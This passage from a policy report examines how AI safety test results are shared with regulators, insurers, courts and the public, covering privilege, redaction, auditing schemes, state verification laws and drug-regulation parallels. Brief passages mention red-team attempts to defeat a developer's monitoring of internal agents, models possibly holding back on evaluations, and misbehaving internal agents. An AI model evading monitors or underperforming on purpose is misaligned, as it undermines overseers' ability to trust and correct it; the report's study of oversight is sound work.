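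The interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, because the researchers did not choose people at random. They also cannot isolate the effect of the Capital One ruling. They are still good evidence of how lawyers who specialize in breaches think, and an AI developer's lawyers would face similar incentives. In the pharmacy example, software would probably record the model's replies automatically, so the advice to delay is the part most likely to disappear.

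### The regulator

A developer may send its report to a regulator because the law requires it or because it hopes to earn some leniency. Voluntarily disclosing a privileged report to an outsider, including a regulator, generally waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless the recipient is an adversary, but a regulator that can fine the developer may be one.

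US courts disagree about whether a company that gives a privileged document to the government can still withhold it from private claimants. In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), a federal appeals court let a company withhold an internal investigation it had given to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *In re Columbia/HCA* (2002), another appeals court refused to let a hospital company do the same, even though it had a confidentiality agreement with the Justice Department. A third court, in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993), ruled that disclosure had waived the protection but left open whether a confidentiality agreement might have prevented this. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have not let companies withhold such documents, so a developer should assume that plaintiffs may get any privileged material it volunteers to the government.

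Supporters of protecting these documents argue that companies will otherwise tell regulators less. The main objection is that a company could choose which opponents may read the same report. For similar reasons, if a company discloses one part of a privileged report, a court may order it to release the rest. Eichen and colleagues warn that this is more likely when the company publishes the favorable results and withholds the others. A company would therefore be making a mistake if its system card quoted only the good scores from a privileged test.

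Waiver matters much less for assessments that a safety law requires. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that technical work does not become privileged because a law demands it, so the developer has no privilege to lose by filing the results. The developer may still want the regulator to keep them confidential, which is a separate protection. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law, so a journalist can't get the report from the state, but a court can still order the developer to produce its own test logs.

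### The insurer

An insurer that would pay for a lawsuit has good reason to help its customer win. US courts let parties with a common legal interest share privileged documents without waiving privilege. But Schwarcz and colleagues found no case that squarely decided whether this rule covers cyber insurers, and most lawyers they interviewed thought sharing documents with them was too risky.

Insurers therefore received almost nothing in writing. One broker described lawyers who presented their findings on slides but would not allow copies or even photographs. Insurers complained that what they heard by phone was often inaccurate or too vague to improve their pricing. One underwriter overhauled a pricing model after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, but did so from personal understanding, "not from real data". Insurers mostly accepted this, partly because a waiver could cost them money and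 partly because demanding customers' reports could drive those customers away. But there were signs of change. A foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and another insurer had drafted a policy that required customers to share such reports.

An AI insurer deciding whether to sell a policy may have a weaker claim to a common interest, because it is still bargaining with the applicant over the price. It also needs less of the tester's report than most other users do. It can price the policy without the phrase if it knows how often ordinary chats trigger the fault and whether the developer has repaired it.

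Suppose the fault raises claims at the pharmacy chain from one chat in 10,000 to one in 1,000. On the earlier assumptions, the premium should be $19,500 for the repaired version and $195,000 for the faulty one. An insurer that can't tell which version the chain uses, and considers them equally likely, would quote about $107,000. A chain with the repaired version would then pay more than five times the right price because the insurer lacks a fact that the developer could safely disclose.

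When reports on a model are missing, insurers cannot always run their own tests instead. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted partners because it could find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Gallagher Re described such restricted models as a fourth category, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. According to figures in Gallagher Re's report, cited by Risk & Insurance, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Defenders therefore have much less time to repair flaws, so it is reasonable to restrict a model that finds them.

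Restricting access to Mythos may achieve less than it appears to. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on the same hacking tests. Gallagher Re warns that keeping independent evaluators away from restricted models "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both". But the institute was able to test Mythos. An insurer can use a trusted evaluator's results without access to the model, if those results include something closer to a loss rate than a hacking score.

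### The public

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

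These rules would rightly let the developer withhold the tester's phrase. The failure rate is harder to classify. It would not help a poisoner much, but the developer might argue that it reveals how well the secret dose checks work. The developer makes the first decision about what is "necessary", and a reader who sees only the redaction cannot judge whether that decision was right.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a developer publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions, so they would know when something important was missing without learning the dangerous detail. This works only if the evaluator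 can annoy the developer without serious consequences, and if the developer's staff feel free to talk to the evaluator.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff could talk to outside evaluators. The company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

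OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

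Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and senior staff supported the work.

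Wang's case does not appear to involve METR. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting, and the company did not remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newer models are to monitor.

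The public evidence isn't enough to settle who is right, because no outsider has seen what Korbak sent to METR or the exact rule he allegedly broke. An employee can also do an assigned job in good faith and still breach a policy, especially if the policy keeps changing. Of the three people OpenAI fired, only Korbak reports being told that the reason was talking to METR, which is not enough to conclude that all three were fired for it. But because the company refuses to give details, other employees have to guess what they may safely share.

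Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Those rules would be useful whichever account is true. California's whistleblower protections would not replace such rules, because they cover certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not those who report to METR.

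### The opposing party and the available remedies

If the pharmacy customer sues, her lawyer will probably obtain most of the tester's report, because its purpose was to help the developer decide on a release. Her expert needs the phrase only if the customer's question contained it or something similar. The developer can ask the judge for a protective order, which limits who may read a document and what they may do with it. If the document contains a trade secret, the judge may let only the lawyers and their experts read it.

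A protective order is one of several ways to share a finding with some people and not others.

| Remedy | Who gets access | Cost to those without access |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered reports | Everyone gets a summary, and approved readers get more | An insurer limited to the summary may have to price without a failure rate |
| Secure viewing | Approved readers inspect the full record on the developer's premises or computers | Other users must trust an account they can't check |
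| Protective order | The parties' lawyers and experts in one lawsuit | Other injured people may have to fight for the same document again |
| Confidential filing | The regulator | Insurers and claimants may never learn that the filing exists |
| Safe harbor for incident reports | The authority that receives the report | An injured person may lose useful evidence |

Tiered reports are the best starting point because readers need different information. The developer could publish the fault's existence and repair date, give insurers the failure rate and model version, and give the phrase only to the regulator and a court's experts. The weakness is that the developer usually designs the tiers. An insurer should be able to apply for a higher tier, and someone other than the developer should decide disputes.

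Secure viewing protects dangerous details better than emailing a report, but it makes the results harder to use. A reader who can't take away a copy may be unable to repeat a calculation or prove months later what the document contained. The *New York Times*' lawyers had a related problem when they lost search results stored on a machine that OpenAI had provided. A secure viewing room should therefore let readers keep their own calculations and store a copy of what they saw that no one can alter.

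Secrecy promised at the start of a case may not last, as OpenAI learned when a judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. For the public, this is an advantage of protective orders over confidential filings, because a judge can reconsider an order when someone challenges it, while an outsider can hardly challenge an undisclosed filing.

Safe harbors encourage companies to report by limiting how others can use a report against them. Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a company does not waive privilege by filing a required report. The Act also keeps the report out of lawsuits, but not records the company made for other purposes. An injured person loses relatively little under a safe harbor written this way, because she can still request the original logs.

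Schwarcz and colleagues propose a broader exchange for cyberattacks, in which companies would get confidentiality for their response to an incident, whether or not they involved lawyers, but would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis. In the pharmacy example, such a rule might keep the tester's advice to delay confidential but require the developer to disclose the failure rate, the model version and the logs. The tester could then write frankly, and the insurer would get the figures it needs.

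Keeping such frank advice confidential could hurt the customer's case, because the advice to delay may be her best evidence that the developer knew the risk was serious. In the earlier example, a developer faced $5 million in court for an undiscovered fault and $15 million for a known but unfixed one. If confidentiality reduced the $15 million to $8 million, searching would save the developer money if it could fix more than three eighths of the faults it found, instead of two thirds. More developers would search, but people injured by a known but unfixed fault would receive $7 million less.

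## Auditors and certificates that several parties rely on

A developer that won't show its test reports to an insurer or the public can let an outside assessor read them and publish a conclusion. Investors similarly rely on accountants instead of reading a company's ledgers themselves. If regulators, insurers and courts all accepted one assessor's work, the developer would have to give access to its systems only once. But all three would need to know which question the assessor answered, how much it saw and who paid it.

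### From scope to publication

Kalkar and colleagues set out a procedure for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The assessor first writes a plan that specifies the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it may affect, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The assessor records this plan before testing begins and explains any later change. The final report separates confirmatory results, which come from the planned tests, from exploratory results, which the assessor found by looking further.

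The assessor then needs information from both the developer, which knows how it trained and tested the model, and the business that uses the model, which has the logs and complaints. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency had trouble with this division. It depended on an outside developer for data about its own automated system, and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records. In the pharmacy example, the assessor would need the developer's account of the dose checks and the chain's chat logs. If a company objects to a request, Kalkar and colleagues would have it propose an alternative and let an arbitrator decide.

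The assessor should be able to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Suppose it plans ten checks and the company blocks the four it expects to fail. A report that counted only the completed checks would misleadingly show six passes out of six. If the report also listed the four blocked checks as unknown, the company would gain much less by withholding evidence.

The company can then dispute a finding or repair the fault. The assessor tests again and checks that any repair has not caused new problems. A separate panel hears technical disputes, and any unresolved disagreement stays in the record. Brundage and colleagues likewise want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. It will be hard to distinguish corrections from attempts to influence the conclusions. For example, the lawyers who spent days arguing against the word "vulnerable" in a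 breach report could have called their objection a factual correction.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the company and the body that oversees assessors receive the full report. A regulator or court also receives it if the company has to correct something. An insurer would get the findings about its customer's system without the developer's trade secrets, and the public would get a short statement of what the assessor examined, the overall result and its limits. A favorable report on the developer's model would not cover the pharmacy chain's chatbot, which has its own instructions and drug database.

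### How much the assessor can see

When two assessors run the same test, the one who had more access to the model can deserve more trust. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
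| AL1, "black box" | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey box" | See some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A large gain in ability |
| AL3, "white box" | See the full internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels of access match the standards the Code mentions, but their reading does not bind the EU's AI Office.

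Deeper access to a model mainly helps assessors miss fewer dangers. An assessor who can only send prompts may not know whether a model that fails a task was unable to do it or was holding back. Time also matters. Some outside evaluators get more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving deeper access, since even a model's word probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and design.

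The highest level isn't always the most useful. An insurer's assessor estimating how often the chain's chatbot gives a wrong dose would learn more from prompts and a sample of real chats than from the model's internal workings. A regulator deciding whether a developer has ruled out a dangerous ability has a much better reason to ask for AL3.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rate the whole audit, not just access to the model. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

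AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require the auditor to take even less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to affect the conclusions.

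Suppose a developer tells an auditor that its staff review every serious safety alert. An auditor at the lowest level might have to report this as the company's claim. With more access, the auditor could compare a sample of alerts with the staff's notes. To reach AAL-4, it would also have to establish that nobody had deleted alerts or invented notes before the audit began. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

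A common scale would help a regulator or a judge compare two audits that are both described as "independent". But a higher level on that scale doesn't make an audit more relevant or a small test more precise. An AAL-4 audit of a developer's defenses against hackers would give the pharmacy chain's insurer no information about doses. And 300 runs without a failure leave an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, regardless of how much the auditor trusts the company.

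Brundage and colleagues also disagree with Kalkar and colleagues about what an auditor should examine. They want audits of the whole company, because harm can come from poor management or from a model the company never releases. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to concern one defined service, and warn against applying it to a developer or a brand. The broader audit suits a regulator checking whether a company follows its safety policy, while the narrower one is better for an insurer or a court dealing with one customer's system. An auditor could do both, but a good result on the broader audit should not count as a result on the narrower one.

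The two papers largely agree on updates. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every conclusion and withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions no longer hold. An insurer could write the same conditions into its policy, so that losing a certificate triggers a review of the price.

### Evaluators inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, proposes giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, usually in the developer's offices, because some risks depend on live systems. An evaluator who tests a copy of a model from outside cannot see whether staff respond when one of the developer's internal agents misbehaves.

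The developer and evaluator have to agree on what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when and on what terms to visit, how much to publish, and whom to tell about a serious problem. Each choice affects who can use the result. An insurer learns almost nothing if the evaluator publishes only a statement that a review took place. A developer that chooses the dates can prepare for them.

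Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that cover the monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended. The evaluator could see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to give reasons for refusing any further request. A named senior employee would review the findings, and serious or unresolved ones would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to follow.

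Two trials show the value and limits of this approach. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

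The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this will make it normal to evaluate AI on the developers' terms. Their objection is fair, because a company that invites evaluators can usually also send them away. But an outside test is a poor substitute for seeing how a company handles its own alerts, so it is better to set the terms in advance than to keep evaluators out.

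The results would be most useful to the developer and its regulator. They could also help a court establish what the company knew. The pharmacy chain's insurer would learn little, because the proposed assessments concern AI inside the developer, not in its customers' businesses.

### A certificate linked to insurance

AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, comes closer to what that insurer needs. It covers the safety and reliability of agents that businesses deploy. It does not address whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, so developers and regulators still need separate tests of dangerous capabilities.

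The underwriting company will insure an agent only if the agent has a certificate, so businesses seek certification voluntarily. According to CSIS, outside evaluators check the agent every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

This arrangement gives the insurer a reason to be strict. In the earlier example, the repaired version of the chain's chatbot justified a premium of $19,500, while the faulty version would lead to about $100,000 in claims a year. An insurer that certified the faulty version by mistake and charged the lower premium would lose about $80,000 a year. An assessor that only collects a fee would not bear that loss.

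However, the insurer has little financial reason to prevent damage above its policy's limit, or to look for harms that the policy excludes or that victims never claim for. If a regulator relied on the certificate, its oversight would have the same gaps.

Quarterly checks can also fall behind the product. Suppose the provider replaces the underlying model every two months, the evaluator tests every three, and no update triggers an extra test. If the two schedules are unrelated, the agent will spend about two thirds of the time running on a version that nobody has tested. An insurer can reduce this risk by requiring a new check after each important update, at some cost to the customer.

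Other groups are developing rival standards. CSIS wants NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to bring the sponsors of these standards together, agree on definitions and test methods, and publish a reference that assessors, underwriters and state regulators could all use. That would make certificates easier to compare, even if each user still needed different tests.

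### What the laws require

State laws differ over whether anyone must undergo an audit and what a certificate is worth afterwards.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who must undergo a check | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Enacted; section takes effect in October 2027 | Nobody | Parties can use a verification as evidence in some private suits |
| California, SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026; state criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |
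| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | None attached to the result, according to CSIS |
| Ohio, HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025; not enacted | Nobody | A presumption that the verified party is not liable |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months | Fines for violations, and protection from most suits for verifiers |

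Connecticut will test the IVO model on a small scale. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that ends on March 31, 2031. CSIS says the pilot starts on July 1, 2027, but the relevant section of the Act takes effect on October 1 of that year. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. That leaves 15 months, probably too little time for many injuries, let alone lawsuits, to show whether verification worked.

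The Act gives IVOs a larger role than CSIS describes. In CSIS's account, the state sets the outcomes and the IVOs work out the technical criteria. Under the Act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk for each hazard, along with the measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the application. One IVO might accept one wrong dose in 1,000 answers and another only one in 10,000, so an insurer or a jury would have to ask which standard a verified model had met.

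California chose a looser system, in which no company has to hire an IVO. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028, after consulting groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Where practicable, the agency must let companies reuse audits they prepared for substantially similar requirements, which could avoid some of the repeated work that a single program is meant to prevent.

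From January 1, 2029, the companion law bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered audit in California without joining a state register, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an insurer's check on how often a chatbot loses money may not qualify.

Illinois has the only enacted requirement in the table. Large frontier developers there must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". An audit can find full compliance without showing that the model is safe, because the developer's safety framework may be vague. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, which contradicts CSIS's complaint that Illinois sets no standards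 for auditors' independence. CSIS is right that the state does not license auditors.

Sources also disagree about whether New York requires third-party audits, but its law probably does not. CSIS states that New York requires them, as Illinois does. However, Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 list of verification and audit laws omits New York. Morrison Foerster also described the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and New York had enacted its RAISE Act by then.

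Congress has not passed an audit requirement either. The June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would apply to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CSIS. These developers would have to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI and give it access to unredacted material, and they could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That might displace the Illinois audits, but CSIS thinks Connecticut's voluntary pilot would be harder to challenge. A separate bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

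These federal proposals concern catastrophic risks. They would give a regulator regular evidence about the largest developers but would leave most of an ordinary insurer's questions unanswered.

### What a certificate does in a lawsuit

Suppose an IVO has verified the model behind the pharmacy chain's chatbot for dosing errors, and the customer who took a wrong dose sues the developer. How much the verification matters in the lawsuit depends on the state.

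In Connecticut, the developer could show the verification to the jury, because the customer is a private party with a claim for personal injury and the hazard falls within the verification's approved scope. The Act doesn't specify how much weight the jury should give it. The developer would lose this benefit if it had acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a repair the IVO required. If a job applicant sued over a biased screening model instead, the verification would be inadmissible, because she would not be claiming personal injury or property damage.

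The state's attorney general could bring an enforcement action over the same wrong doses, and the developer could not use the verification as a defense. Connecticut has therefore created a certificate that counts in some private suits but not in the state's own cases. This is sensible for a pilot because the state can still act against the developer if an approved IVO makes a mistake.

California's law makes an audit performed to one of the state's identified standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a suit over harm. The clause refers to whether an audit was performed, not whether the system passed, so a customer might use an audit that found faults. Earlier versions of the bill favored developers much more. Under one version, described in the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless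 the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. CSIS, which wrote before the final vote, still describes the bill as offering protection from liability.

Ohio's proposal would go furthest. According to CSIS, a court would presume that a verified party is not liable for harm within the verified category. To defeat the presumption, the customer would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material lie to the IVO, or concealment of a serious risk discovered later. That standard is higher than "more likely than not". If the developer gave the IVO its report of 50 wrong doses in 10,000 answers and the IVO approved the model anyway, the customer could not defeat the presumption just by showing that the developer was careless to release it.

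A strong legal effect gives companies a reason to pay for verification when no law forces them to, but it also makes the IVO's mistakes more harmful to injured people. A presumption would be easier to defend if someone other than the developer chose the IVO.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that letting AI developers choose and pay their own verifiers will repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors bought risky mortgage debt that had the top rating.

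Letting developers choose among verifiers can make a pass less reliable even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try all five has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of getting at least one pass for an unsafe model. If each verifier also passes 90% of safe models, and half of all models are safe, a pass from a single assigned verifier means an 82% chance that the model is safe. If developers can try all five and show only a pass, that figure falls to about 60%. An insurer that still assumed 82% would underprice the risk.

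The incentive to shop around grows with the legal value of the certificate. If a pass would save the developer $8 million in expected lawsuits, another attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth $1.6 million, which is more than a $500,000 fee. If the pass would save only $1 million, the attempt is worth $200,000, which is less than the fee. Ohio's presumption would therefore create a greater incentive to shop around than California's rule.

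CSIS replies that the IVO laws include safeguards against this problem. IVOs work under a public license, and their staff may not own shares in or work for the companies they verify. Ohio would remove the legal protection from a verification obtained by misrepresentation. Insurers that rely on a verification would still risk their own money.

CSIS has an interest in this argument because Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, sponsored the CSIS paper defending it, as the paper discloses. *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's bill, and CSIS reports that the Connecticut bill's champion built it directly on Fathom's framework. The sponsorship doesn't make the reply wrong, but the paper and the two bills do not amount to several independent endorsements.

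Parts of the reply are weak. CSIS says nobody supervised the rating agencies, but Kalkar and colleagues describe them as government-designated, so a license alone is not enough. CSIS also says that both state schemes ban shareholdings and employment ties. Connecticut's Act has no such express ban, and applicants only submit their policies on independence and conflicts of interest. Ohio's rule on misrepresentation would apply to a developer that lied, but not to a lenient verifier that had all the facts.

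A ban on shareholdings does not stop an independent verification organization (IVO) from wanting next year's contract. California lets IVOs accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An IVO that fails a model would still get paid for that job, but the developer could hire someone else next time. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

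The strongest safeguard in the enacted IVO laws may be Connecticut's power to withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in its methods. This gives IVOs a reason not to be lenient. It should work better for wrong doses, which happen often enough to expose a bad verifier, than for catastrophes, where the first evidence would come too late. The federal draft would weaken this kind of pressure by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. Without some protection, though, few firms might agree to verify a model whose failure could bankrupt them.

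Kalkar and colleagues would not let developers choose their own independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would select, assign and pay the IVOs. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original IVO could block. The administrator would have no part in deciding which organizations qualify as IVOs.

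Parts of this plan have precedents. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and they cannot choose a different reviewer. US public companies fund the board that inspects their auditors, although they still hire the auditors. The closest match is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

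A fund would not remove every source of bias. Many evaluators know the developers' staff socially and share their views about which risks matter. The administrator could also assign work only to the few evaluators who understand the subject. If only two of five IVOs know enough about biology, a developer can easily guess who will examine its biological tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and they want a separate body to inspect the auditors' work.

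A pooled fund would need new legislation. An easier first step would be to require developers to register every assessment before it begins and disclose how each one ended. An insurer could then give a pass that followed four failures less weight than a pass at the first attempt.

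## Shared and separate evidence in other industries

Drug regulators, car insurers and air-accident investigators had to decide who could rely on whose evidence long before AI developers did. European drug regulators and the bodies that advise payers have tried to agree on a single trial that would serve both. In the United States, the government and insurers run separate crash tests. Congress has barred air-accident investigators' conclusions from lawsuits over damages. Cyber insurers have had to price a fast-changing risk largely from what customers told them.

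### Medicines

A drug regulator such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It may accept a comparison with a placebo, or sometimes no comparison. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies study how much better the drug is than the treatment patients already get, which the health systems paying for it want to know. In Germany, as *Towards a Unified European View of Clinical Evidence* explains, a new drug has to show an added benefit over standard care to justify a higher price. A company can therefore run a trial that wins approval but doesn't support the price it wants.

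In 2010, EMA and several HTA bodies began jointly advising companies on their planned trials. *How aligned are the perspectives of EU regulators and HTA bodies* (Tafuri, Pagnini and colleagues, 2016) compared the answers both sides gave in 31 of these procedures. The HTA bodies fully agreed with the regulators in 61% of the 518 clear answers, partly agreed in 23% and disagreed in 16%.

| Subject of the question | Full agreement | Disagreement |
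|---|---|---|
| Which patients to study | 77% | 9% |
| Which outcomes to measure | 60% | 12% |
| Other features of the trial, such as its length | 60% | 21% |
| The overall evidence on safety and benefit | 59% | 23% |
| Which treatment to compare the drug with | 44% | 30% |

HTA bodies agreed with regulators about as often as they agreed with one another. Tafuri and colleagues found 87% agreement between pairs of HTA bodies, counting answers with minor differences as agreement. On a similar basis, agreement with regulators was 84% (61% + 23%). HTA bodies disagreed more with regulators than with each other about the choice of comparison treatment (30% of answers, compared with 21% of pairs).

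The team looked closely at seven disputes over the comparison treatment. In two, the obvious solution was a trial with three groups, one each for the new drug, the regulator's preferred comparison and the payers' preferred comparison. With 300 patients in each group, the trial would need 900 patients instead of 600. In four other disputes, the parties discussed an indirect comparison, which uses results from separate trials. An indirect comparison is cheaper but less certain, because the trials may have enrolled different kinds of patient. The last dispute required a redesigned trial.

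EMA's *Report of the pilot on parallel regulatory-health technology assessment scientific advice* (2016) concluded that one trial design or one development program could meet the needs of both regulators and health technology assessment bodies in most cases. A program can contain several trials, so this does not show that a single trial would usually be enough. The agreement figures come from company-written minutes of meetings meant to reduce disagreement, and many of the researchers worked for the agencies involved. The study is good evidence that the two sides can agree on a plan. It could not show whether the trials later satisfied them both, because only one of the 31 procedures had led to an approved drug by then.

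Tafuri, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed up in *The impact of parallel regulatory–health technology assessment scientific advice on clinical development* by examining what companies did with the advice. All 21 studies used a main outcome that suited the regulator and at least one HTA body, but only 12 used a comparison treatment that suited both. Companies were more inclined to follow the regulator when choosing a comparison treatment, which makes sense because they can't sell a drug without approval. An AI developer would probably also favor a regulator that could block its release over an insurer that could only raise a customer's premium.

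Joint advice can also compromise the advisers. BioCentury's *EMA-HTA parallel reviews raise red flags* reports a warning from medicines advocates that agencies selling confidential advice "essentially become co-developers". Britain's HTA body, NICE, charged between about £38,000 and £91,000 for its standard advice, according to *A systematic review of the early dialogue frameworks* (Ibargoyen-Roteta, Galnares-Cordero and colleagues, 2022). The French body charges nothing and bars staff who advised on a product from assessing it later. A regulator that helped design an AI developer's tests could adopt the French rule on staffing, but it would need enough specialists for two teams.

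Since January 2025, European Union law has provided for HTA bodies from different countries to advise a company together, sometimes in parallel with EMA. Barbuto (2026), in *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*, counted seven consultations that began in 2025, all since completed, and seven more that began in the first half of 2026. *From regulatory decision to health technology assessment* (Berntgen and Manent) reports that four parallel consultations were selected in 2025 and that one, for a cancer treatment, dropped out. Berntgen (2026), in *Regulatory/ HTA interface under the HTAR*, lists the other three as complete. Two of the 2026 consultations are also parallel. ISPOR's *Parallel Joint Scientific Consultations under the EU HTA Regulation*, the outline of a 2026 conference panel, still treats the usefulness of the advice as an open question.

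The same law requires HTA bodies to assess some new drugs jointly, and the first assessment shows that evidence sufficient for a regulator can be of little use to a payer. In February 2026, EMA recommended conditional approval of tovorafenib, a drug for a childhood brain tumor. EMA's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ojemda* (2026) cites a trial of 77 patients, all of whom took the drug and 52.6% of whom responded. The HTA bodies had eight questions about how the drug compared with other treatments in particular groups of patients. According to *Access in all areas* (2026), a journal commentary, the company offered comparisons for two, and the assessors accepted only one as usable.

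That comparison used 12 of the trial's patients. The company gave each patient a weight, *w*, so that the group would resemble the patients in another drug's trial. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

After weighting, the 12 patients amounted to an effective sample of 5.81, about the same as counting six patients fully and excluding the other six. The only statistically significant result favored the other treatment, but the sample was too small to show that tovorafenib was worse. The joint report gives no overall verdict, so each country still decides what to pay. By December 1, 2026, the EU had published six such reports, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026).

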